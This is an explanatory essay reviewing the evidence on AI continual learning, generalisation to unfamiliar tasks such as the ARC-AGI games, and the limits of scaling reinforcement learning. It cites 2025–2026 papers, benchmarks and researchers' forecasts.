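The Atari argument is easier to test. In several papers, researchers have trained transformers to imitate how another system, the teacher, learns, and some report that the transformers learned how to learn. Byrnes doubts these results, because a transformer whose training data shows the teacher becoming an expert may have just copied the expert's strategy. He suggests cutting off the training data well before the teacher finishes improving. A transformer that then keeps improving beyond anything in that data has learned more than a strategy.

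One commenter tried something similar on a very small scale, training a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to imitate an algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning until step 100. This shows that a network can imitate a learning algorithm in a simple case. But this algorithm mostly needs to store how often it has tried each machine and what it won, which is far simpler than a million changes to a network's weights.

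It is hard to test in a laboratory whether ordinary jobs require this kind of learning. Researchers would have to follow agents in the same workplace for months and check whether the agents stop repeating mistakes.

### What can change after release

An AI agent has several parts that can change while it is in use, and developers have working versions of all of them.

| What changes | Example | Main difficulty |
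|---|---|---|
| Weights | Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, with reinforcement learning on users' sessions, as often as every five hours | New training can damage old abilities |
| Context window | A chatbot's suggestions improve after the user rewrites a paragraph | The lesson ends with the session |
| Memory bank | Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md | The agent has to apply the right note at the right time |
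| Harness | SICA, an experimental coding agent, edits the program that runs it | Existing methods explore only a few kinds of change |
| Tools | Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, saved programs it had written and reused them | A bad tool can go on doing harm |

Better models use their notes better. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* compares how two models handle an irrelevant note about apples. Claude ignores it, while Kimi K2.5 always brings it up. Ordinary training can improve a model's ability to tell when a note applies, so part of the problem Patel described may shrink without any new method of learning. The essay expects notes and long contexts to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

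A company's models also learn, in a sense, from one generation to the next, because developers see what went wrong with one model and train the next one differently. This changes the weights, but it is slow and mostly passes on lessons useful to many customers, so it would not teach a model one podcaster's taste in clips.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious way to give a model lasting knowledge is to keep training it, but training on new material often destroys older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's early 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models.

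A model with two weights, a and b, can show how learning a new task erases an old one. Its output is a times the first input plus b times the second. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2, so a = 1 and b = 1 works. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right answer is 3. Starting from the task A weights, training on task B alone raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1, because b has no effect when its input is 0. The model now gets task B right but answers 4 on task A. The weights a = 3 and b = −1 would have solved both tasks, but task B's data contains no information about what b should be. A network can therefore forget an old task even when it has the capacity to handle both.

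Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, which leads to a solution that works for both. They can also leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on, using a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If W is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, W has about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 have 65,536 between them, or about 0.4% as many. The add-on is cheap and easy to remove, but the news site Transformer warns that it suits small updates better than large new skills.

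Continual learning already works in some narrow systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Bosch's models have to learn new configurations without forgetting the old ones, and keeping all the past sensor data is often impractical. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. But a maintenance model has one well-defined job, and what happens to the machine eventually shows whether the model's prediction was right. Corrections to a language model's essay provide a much vaguer signal.

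Some researchers want to change the architecture instead. Google's Titans adds a small memory network whose weights change when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. Google's Nested Learning design has layers that learn at different speeds, so that fast ones can absorb new information and slow ones can preserve old knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the approach probably just makes models "forget a little bit less". Google did not test whether HOPE could pick up new skills in real settings.

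### Turning a document into weights

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) avoids slow retraining by using a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. The hypernetwork reads a document once and generates these weights as a LoRA add-on. With the add-on attached, the language model can answer questions about the document without the text in its context window.

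The hypernetwork learns a shortcut for an older method, context distillation. In that method, a "teacher" copy of the model sees a document c and a question x, while a "student" copy sees only the question. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimize

KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p′(y | x) )

where p and p′ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to an answer y, and KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. When the difference is zero, the student answers as if it had the document in front of it. But this requires separate training for every document. Charakorn and colleagues instead trained one hypernetwork on a very large number of documents, so that it can produce a suitable add-on for a new document straight away.

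The main tests of the method used a small Google model with two billion parameters. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, the model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the text in view. On questions that require combining facts from long documents, it reached about 86% and took 0.2 seconds to absorb each document. Ordinary context distillation with 25 practice questions reached about 75% and took nearly eight minutes. In a simpler test, the model had to recall a four-digit number hidden in a long text. It did so almost perfectly for texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although its context window holds only 8,000.

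Later papers have extended the idea. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports better results than earlier hypernetworks, though still worse than having the full text in context. *Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to a version of DeepSeek v4 with 284 billion parameters. After absorbing an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points better than without the add-on. This measures how well the model can reproduce a document, and the method has not yet been tested on real tasks.

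These systems are fast enough to remove one practical objection to changing a model's weights during use. But the systems mainly store what a document contains, while Patel's editors learned by trying things and seeing what worked. Byrnes says that Doc-to-LoRA does not meet his definition of real continual learning for much the same reason. An agent would also accumulate thousands of add-ons over time and need to combine them, a problem that *Latent Merger* (2026) studies.

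### Eight ways of learning compared

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) is one of the more direct comparisons between taking notes and changing weights. It compared eight methods on a series of changing tasks, using one small model, Qwen3-8B. Some methods rewrote the model's instructions, some retrained its weights, and others compressed its context.

In one test, the model had to learn tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt, raised the financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. So lessons kept as notes can be lost too. SDFT, which retrains the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version, was the only method that finished at or above the starting level in all three subjects.

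The results were quite different when facts changed. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and checked whether the model learned new facts without corrupting unchanged ones, scoring answers from 0 to 1. With SDFT, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did best at learning new facts without damaging unchanged ones. But it did badly at predicting from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise, a task where the feedback is mostly noise.

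The test closest to real work had agents carry out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Giving Qwen-32B notes from earlier attempts raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Retraining the smaller Qwen3-8B on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success rate on three-step chains from zero to 40%, but only to 6.7% on ten-step chains. The retraining result is weaker evidence than the result with notes that agents can learn from their own experience, because the retrained model was copying a better agent.

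These rankings may not hold for the best models, which are much larger and reason before they answer. The finding that continual learning is several different problems will probably hold up better. A method that protects old knowledge can stop a model from correcting that knowledge, and a method that learns quickly from clear feedback can fail when the feedback is noisy. A single new idea might therefore solve Patel's problem in some jobs but not in others.

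### Was it solved in 2026?

Anthropic's researchers were unusually optimistic about this problem. In August 2025 Dario Amodei said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, one of its researchers, predicted that it would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) reports that he made the prediction on the No Priors podcast.

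Amodei has also suggested that the lack of on-the-job learning might turn out not to be a real barrier. According to a summary by Stellar Moments, he said this in February 2026, when Patel asked him how a model could match an editor with six months' experience. He pointed to how well the results of pretraining and reinforcement learning carry over to new tasks. He and Douglas could both be right about how useful future models will be, but only Douglas's prediction requires someone to solve continual learning.

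By early December 2026, the prediction had not come true in the sense that Patel cares about. In August, Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still had Patel describing what would happen once continual learning worked. On November 30, IBTimes UK's *Advitya Chhabra Is Working on the Problem AI Agents Keep Repeating* (2026) profiled a start-up trying to spare users from correcting the same mistake repeatedly. Cursor's frequent updates are the best counterexample, because they change a widely used model's weights based on its work. But they improve one shared coding model rather than giving each customer an assistant that learns their particular job.

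Companies might hold back a model that learns on the job even if they knew how to build one. Running a model is cheap partly because thousands of conversations share the same weights. Patel estimates that serving a single user with fully personal weights might be less than a hundredth as efficient. LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, would avoid much of this cost, but they have less capacity for new skills.

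Safety is another obstacle. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk, points out that many methods for testing and aligning models assume the model will not change afterwards. A model that learned from everyone it talked to could also learn from people who wanted to corrupt it. The lack of a product that learns on the job is therefore only moderate evidence that the method is missing.

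Douglas's forecast is hard to score precisely because he did not define "satisfying". A fair test, based on Patel's example, would be to give an AI video editor and a newly hired human the same corrections for six months, then see whose work needs less fixing.

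## Do AI systems generalise too poorly for unfamiliar situations?

An AI video editor would need fewer corrections if it could apply more of what it learned from other shows. Researchers call this generalisation, which means doing well on cases that differ from the ones a system learned from. The difference can be small, as when a model adds two numbers it has never seen together, or large, as when it uses ordinary bookkeeping knowledge to spot a new kind of fraud.

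A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer examples to reach a given error rate on new cases. An inefficient learner can still generalise well if someone can supply enough examples.

Models learn language from far more text than people hear as children. By a common estimate, a child has heard roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. The largest K2 model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because the model also learns law, chemistry and programming from its text, while the child can also learn by seeing, hearing and talking to people. But even if the model needed only 1% of its text to learn language, that would be about 1,500 times as much as the child needs.

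### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks this gap is the central problem. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example was a programming model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. Yet the same models do very well on hard tests. Sutskever suspects that companies choose reinforcement learning tasks with the tests in mind, so scores rise faster than usefulness.

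Sutskever describes two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks models are a more extreme version of the first.

Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, an example he credits to Yann LeCun, but a five-year-old already sees well enough to drive. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people still learn them quickly and reliably, so he concludes that people probably have a better way of learning. The argument is reasonable, but people invented mathematics and programming languages and presumably shaped them to suit human minds.

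His proposed remedy is only partly public. One part is a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the task ends:

V(s) = the expected total reward from situation s onward

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before a program grades the result, and every step then gets the same credit or blame. A good value function would warn the model earlier, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. But Sutskever says a model can learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly. He has ideas about the deeper principle but declined to describe them, so nobody outside his company can assess them.

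Sutskever also said that 100 times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. A company could test his diagnosis more directly by training a model heavily in one field and measuring how much it improved in fields left out of the training. If it improved as much as a person given similar practice, he would be wrong. Outsiders can't easily run this test because they don't know what the leading models have already been trained on.

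### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet separates skill from intelligence. A chess program has a lot of skill, but its developers may have bought that skill with millions of practice games. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. In a much simplified form:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)]

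More practice raises skill but also raises the denominator, so it does not count as greater intelligence.

Chollet proposes combining neural networks with program search. To solve a grid puzzle, a computer assembles short programs from operations such as "rotate" and "recolor", and keeps those that turn every example input into the right output. A program that fits three examples has a fair chance of capturing the puzzle's rule. But 50 operations can form more than 15 billion six-step programs, so Chollet wants a neural network to suggest which ones to try.

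François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use only simple ideas such as objects and counting, so prior knowledge gives nobody much advantage. Two people scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In 2024, ARC Prize began a $1 million contest to find out whether AGI needs new ideas. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best score on the private puzzles rose that year from 33% to 55.5%, well short of the 85% target. Some of the best entries used neural networks to guide a search through possible programs. OpenAI's o3 then passed 85%, at about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 cost about $12 per puzzle, largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel.

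ARC Prize concluded that brute-force search could solve too many of the original puzzles. In 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the grids but used harder rules. At least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle. The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize.

The next jump came from refinement loops, in which a system proposes an answer, checks it and tries again. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from the company Poetiq that has a language model write code for each puzzle, runs the code and repairs its errors. This method is close to what Chollet had proposed, except that a general language model does the searching. Poetiq's system reached a verified 54% in December 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 later scored around 70%, according to IntuitionLabs. *ARC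 Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 contest passed 85% with systems that run offline, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment. About 500 members of the public tried the games. For each level, ARC Prize set the human baseline at the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. A system scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

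The leading models scored very poorly at first. On the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish, the best verified score was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

Part of the trouble was that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again before each move, using only short notes and a record of its actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages instead of deleting them. With these changes, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and its output fell to a sixth of its previous amount, according to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6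 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

Zeng and colleagues used a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan. With this harness, two Claude models together scored about 99% on the public games. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better result.

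*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) gives the model's scores on the semi-private games under two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning.

| Date | Model | Notes only | Reasoning kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
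| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

The runs in which the model kept its earlier reasoning seem the fairer comparison with human players, because people remember their own reasoning. The gap between the columns is also relevant to the argument about learning on the job, because it shows how much worse a model can perform when it has to rely on its notes.

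ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems, but Astra used fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet's theory implies that a system relying on stored skill should do badly on this test, so the result is strong evidence against the view that the current approach cannot cope with unfamiliar rules.

Astra's result doesn't show that it is as intelligent as a person by Chollet's definition, because the action count leaves out everything a model experienced before the game began. Keeping the games hidden prevents a model from memorizing solutions, but a developer could still train it on thousands of similar games. Astra's 99.9% run also cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game. At that rate, people could attempt all 135 games for under $1,800.

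Some researchers use the ARC puzzles to study sample efficiency directly. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that result for a small transformer trained from scratch on about a thousand puzzles. The model scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. By December 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Progress on such puzzles evidently doesn't require enormous pretraining, though it is still unclear how far the small models' methods would carry over to other work.

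The same GPT-6 Astra completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Either the games leave out most of what makes real work unfamiliar, or unfamiliarity is not the main reason agents fail at it. Both explanations have some support. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Many of the failed projects, however, involve familiar things such as floor plans and videos. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is supposed to test whether systems can come up with new ideas, which may be closer to what the CRUX research agents lacked.

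### LeCun's world models

LeCun thinks language models lack a good model of how the physical world changes when somebody acts in it. Text leaves out much of what a child learns by watching and touching things. He thinks predicting video pixel by pixel is a poor substitute for that experience. In a film of a car on a tree-lined road, nobody can predict how every leaf will move, and a network trained to do so will use much of its capacity on details that don't matter.

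His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder, E, turns the present scene x into a list of numbers that describes it in the abstract, and does the same for a later scene y. A predictor, P, estimates the later description from the earlier one and the action taken, a. Training then reduces the squared distance between the estimate and the real thing:

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

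The encoder can leave out the leaves because the system never has to redraw the scene. But if E produced the same numbers for every scene, the distance would be zero even though the system had learned nothing. Developers have to prevent this, for example by penalizing descriptions that vary too little. To choose an action, the system tries several in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

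LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build models of this kind. Meta had already tried the idea on robots with V-JEPA 2, which it trained on more than a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then pick up and move objects in laboratories that were new to it. It is encouraging that so little robot data was needed, but the tasks were short and simple.

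Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is only weak evidence against LeCun's position. Astra kept notes on objects, positions and rules, so it clearly built some kind of world model. But LeCun is mainly concerned with physical scenes, which are continuous, noisy and partly hidden, and a grid with fixed rules is none of these. Much stronger evidence against his position would be a robot run by a model of the current type that learned new household chores with as little practice as a JEPA robot of similar size.

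### Marcus's symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks need explicit symbols, including variables like the x in algebra, which can stand for anything. Since the 1990s, he has illustrated this with a simple network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones. Every even binary number ends in 0, so training sets the weights for the last digit to produce 0 whatever the input. Given 1011, the network outputs 1010. A program with the rule "return x" would copy any number correctly.

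Today's models can copy odd numbers, but Marcus expects similar failures wherever they have little training data. He wants hybrids in which neural networks recognize patterns and a symbolic system applies rules. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, offers some support for this. Their solver contains no neural network, yet it scores 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The neural system's winning score was 24%, though it may have been on different puzzles. Case and Danger don't recommend going back to purely symbolic AI.

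Marcus would have a harder time explaining a network that reliably applied unfamiliar rules without any symbolic parts or tools for running code. Astra comes close to this. ARC Prize let it run code only in a separate test. In its ordinary runs, it planned sequences of moves in a shorthand it had made up, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Explicit symbols therefore seem to help, as Marcus says, but engineers did not have to build this notation into the network.

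Marcus has also argued that a language model that uses a code interpreter is already a hybrid. By that definition, nearly every agent of 2026 is a hybrid, and their success supports him. Building such a hybrid is also a much smaller change than replacing the current approach, since developers can add an interpreter without changing the model's architecture.

### What behavior leaves out

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that AI's abilities are so uneven because models learn from what people write and do, which reveals little about some of the mental processes behind it. A finished essay, for example, does not record the moment when its writer noticed that the plan wasn't working. The researchers call such hidden processes cognitive dark matter. Their examples include metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and cognitive flexibility, which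 includes dropping a strategy that has stopped working.

Researchers asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web application with three chess positions in which the player can checkmate in one move. Each model tried ten times, and none succeeded reliably. The models wrote good code for the board and its movable pieces, but the positions were often illegal. When the researchers gave Claude Code repeated feedback, it kept inventing positions, although it could have checked them with a chess library it had already loaded.

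Their statistical evidence comes from METR's time horizons. If the risk of a fatal error is the same at every moment of a task, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. A lower ratio means success falls more slowly on longer tasks, as it would if a worker caught its own mistakes. The ratio is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. For workers that succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, the researchers' formula predicts a success rate on ten-hour tasks of 11% if the risk of error is constant, 34% for a model and 60% for a person.

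This evidence is weaker than it looks. The people in METR's data have a 50% horizon of about 90 minutes, so a ratio of 0.04 implies that they fail one in five tasks of less than four minutes. Gaps in their expertise seem a likelier explanation than an unusual ability to correct errors. Any mix of easy and impossible tasks flattens the curve, and GPT-5's results show such a mix, with many tasks it either always or never completed. The models' 50% horizon also grew 240-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos while the ratio hardly changed, so whatever the ratio measures has not held back progress on longer tasks.

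Mineault and colleagues also surveyed 37 benchmarks from the launch reports of three models. Very few tested abilities such as flexibility or social reasoning, though ARC-AGI-2 was one that did. Large brain-imaging datasets also concentrate on vision and language, where AI is already strong. But AI learned to see and write from pictures and text, without brain scans, so this overlap does not show that a lack of brain data caused AI's weaknesses in other abilities.

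Unlike LeCun, they would keep the transformer but train it on recordings of eye movements, brain activity and people thinking aloud, and on estimates of hidden mental states from psychological models. They suggest about 500 hours of data as a first milestone. If that much data helped no more than ordinary training data of the same cost, their proposal would look much less promising. Their August version still cited the ARC tests as evidence that models are inflexible. A month later, Astra beat the human baseline on the newest of these tests, apparently without the training they propose.

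### Can broad training make everything familiar?

Developers could also train models on so many situations that few remain unfamiliar, even if the models generalise no better than they do now. Patel suggested a version of this to Sutskever, in which a company whose model does well in coding competitions but shows poor judgment would add training tasks that require judgment.

Suppose a job has ten features, such as the client's industry, the software and the file format, and each has ten variants. There are then ten billion possible jobs, and a million training tasks would cover at most one in ten thousand of them. But a model that can learn the variants separately and combine them has only 100 things to learn. Broad training therefore still depends on one kind of generalisation, recombining familiar parts.

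One of the ARC-AGI-3 games, tu93, is a good test of this because it combines a maze with guards and moving patrols. In the separate test where Astra could run code, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then wrote others to handle combat and patrols, and one to check its predictions against the screen. Mazes, combat and patrols appear in many games, so probably none of the parts was new to Astra, but their combination was. Broad training seems to have been enough in this case, though it wasn't for the chess application, where the older models knew both chess and web programming but did not use one to check the other.

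In tu93, the next screen reveals when an agent's prediction was wrong. Muse Spark got no such signal from the law firm's accounts, which were consistent with each other but wrong. More practice with accounts would help an agent like Muse Spark only if its training rewarded it for investigating further.

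## Can training reach tasks that no program can grade?

To reward an agent like Muse Spark for investigating a law firm's accounts properly, a developer needs some way to recognise a good investigation. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the work. Much of the recent progress in reasoning models and agents comes from rewards based on such checks, known as verifiable rewards, but nobody knows how to write a program that can check the work in most jobs.

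### How a pass or fail changes the weights

Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and the developer has a set of tests that the repaired program should pass. The model tries eight times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. A program runs the tests and gives each attempt a reward of 1 for passing or 0 for failing. GRPO, a widely used training method, then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

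A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If two of the eight attempts pass, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each success gets an A of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make the words in successful attempts more likely and the words in failed ones less likely, in proportion to A. It then moves on to another task.

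If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing, so developers need tasks that the model sometimes gets right. Even then, a long attempt produces only a single pass or fail. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that this training provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining. Developers make up for this by running an enormous number of attempts.

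### Work that nobody can replay

Patel argued in June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that a task also has to be repeatable, or "grindable". A developer can give a thousand agents copies of the same software project and let them all work at once. An Amazon order is just as easy to check, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practicing the same purchase. Developers have to build copies of shops, email services and office software instead, which takes a lot of work.

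Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why agents have learned to operate computers more slowly than they learned to code. He expects the problem to shrink once coding agents can build accurate copies. He sees no similar solution for winning a court case, building a company or getting a candidate elected. These take months or years, other people react to what the agent does, and nobody can go back to the start and try something different.

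Luck makes strategy especially hard to learn this way. Suppose one strategy gives a new product a 55% chance of success and another gives it 50%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,600 trials of each. An agent could attempt a small coding task that many times in a day, but a company launches its product once.

### An environment for every skill

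AI companies buy or build thousands of practice environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and graders. One might teach a model to use a web browser, another to build financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that this effort is a sign that AGI is not close. He reasoned that teaching models each skill in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job. If they won't, they still lack an ability that every new employee has, since people do not need to rehearse every program they might use.

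Patel describes a dinner where a biologist talked about looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point. The biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and building a separate training program for each such task would not be worth the cost. Human workers are valuable because they can learn a hundred such tasks without a special training program for each.

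Patel considers two replies. The first is that companies need these environments only to create an automated AI researcher, which will then invent a better way to learn. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. He also notes that companies train models to make consultants' PowerPoint slides, which an AI researcher does not need to do. The second reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

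Companies' behavior is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A company that expected to solve on-the-job learning in three years would still want to sell a good spreadsheet agent now. By June 2026 Patel himself thought the environments were producing agents competent enough to send into real workplaces, where a later method could let them learn from experience. On that view, the environments are a step toward on-the-job learning, and building them gives little indication of how far away it is.

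### Do trained skills transfer?

Companies are betting that an agent trained in enough environments will pick up habits that help everywhere, such as planning, checking its work and trying another approach when stuck. A reader who replied to Patel's December essay compared this with pretraining, in which varied text gave models a broad understanding of the world. The reader also imagined a large group of agents that identifies the skills it lacks, builds environments to teach those skills and retrains itself. Such a group might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person but still learn faster, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting it. The reader accepted that this would not teach the group to win a war, since it could not send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

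Early experiments gave this bet little support. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared a range of public models before and after reinforcement learning. They also trained models in one field at a time and tested them in others. In both studies, models improved greatly on tasks similar to the training tasks but inconsistently on others, and sometimes not at all when the new field required a different kind of reasoning.

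This is good evidence that practice in one field is not enough. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of practice in thousands of environments, which few researchers outside the big companies can afford to study. According to *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (August 2026), most open research still involved training models in a single field, usually code or mathematics, and reporting the gains in that field.

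It is also hard to tell what causes transfer when it does happen. A model trained on mathematics usually gets its rewards from a checking program, while a model trained on conversation gets them from a reward model. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) points out that comparing two such models cannot separate the effect of the tasks from that of the reward, so its experiments vary the two independently. When a model is trained in several fields, an update that helps in one may also hurt in another. *CARE-RL* (2026) lists several attempts to prevent such conflicts, including balancing the tasks and training on the fields one after another. The K2 Team's method of training separate copies and merging them also keeps the fields apart.

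People who train models are more optimistic. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. Patel's December essay had quoted Millidge as moving toward longer timelines because companies had to pay so many experts for examples. Millidge still said that if there is no superintelligence by 2036, his default explanation would be a lasting gap between simulation and reality, though he thought this unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, agreed that models could remain limited by poor judgment and an inability to check themselves.

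Patel's evidence against strong transfer is Amodei's remark that models may get worse when given longer contexts than they were trained on. Patel asks why skills would carry over from office exercises to building a business if they don't carry over from short tasks to long ones. But Amodei was talking about the length of the input, not the task, and Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

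### Ord's million-fold estimate

Even if skills transfer, more practice requires more computing power. In the same October 2025 essay, Ord tried to estimate how much, starting with two charts OpenAI had published for o1. One shows the model's score on a hard mathematics exam rising with the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other with the time the model spends thinking about each answer. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but both axes seem to cover a hundredfold increase.

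Increasing the amount of thinking a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing reinforcement learning a hundredfold raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. To get the same improvement from training alone, OpenAI would therefore need 100², or 10,000, times as much of it. A later chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

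Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining than the last, and earlier estimates suggested that a model would need about 1,000 times more thinking to match one such step. Since reinforcement learning needs the square of that factor:

100 × pretraining ≈ 1,000 × thinking ≈ 1,000,000 × reinforcement learning

The early increases added little to total training compute because companies had started with so little reinforcement learning (RL). But a chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 the company had used as much compute on RL as on pretraining for its Grok 4 model. From that point, ten times more RL would multiply total training compute by 5.5, and a million times more would multiply it by about 500,000. Ord rounded that up to a million and compared it to replacing every chip in xAI's data center with five new data centers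 of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity. He thought one more tenfold increase in RL might bring another jump in reasoning but would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replied that this was a lot to conclude from a few points on unlabeled charts. It cited research in which a newer training method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, although with far less computing than o1 used. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's million-fold increase to a thousand-fold one, because the number of zeros would halve. Epoch AI also estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. For example, getting 27% on a difficult mathematics benchmark took about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December.

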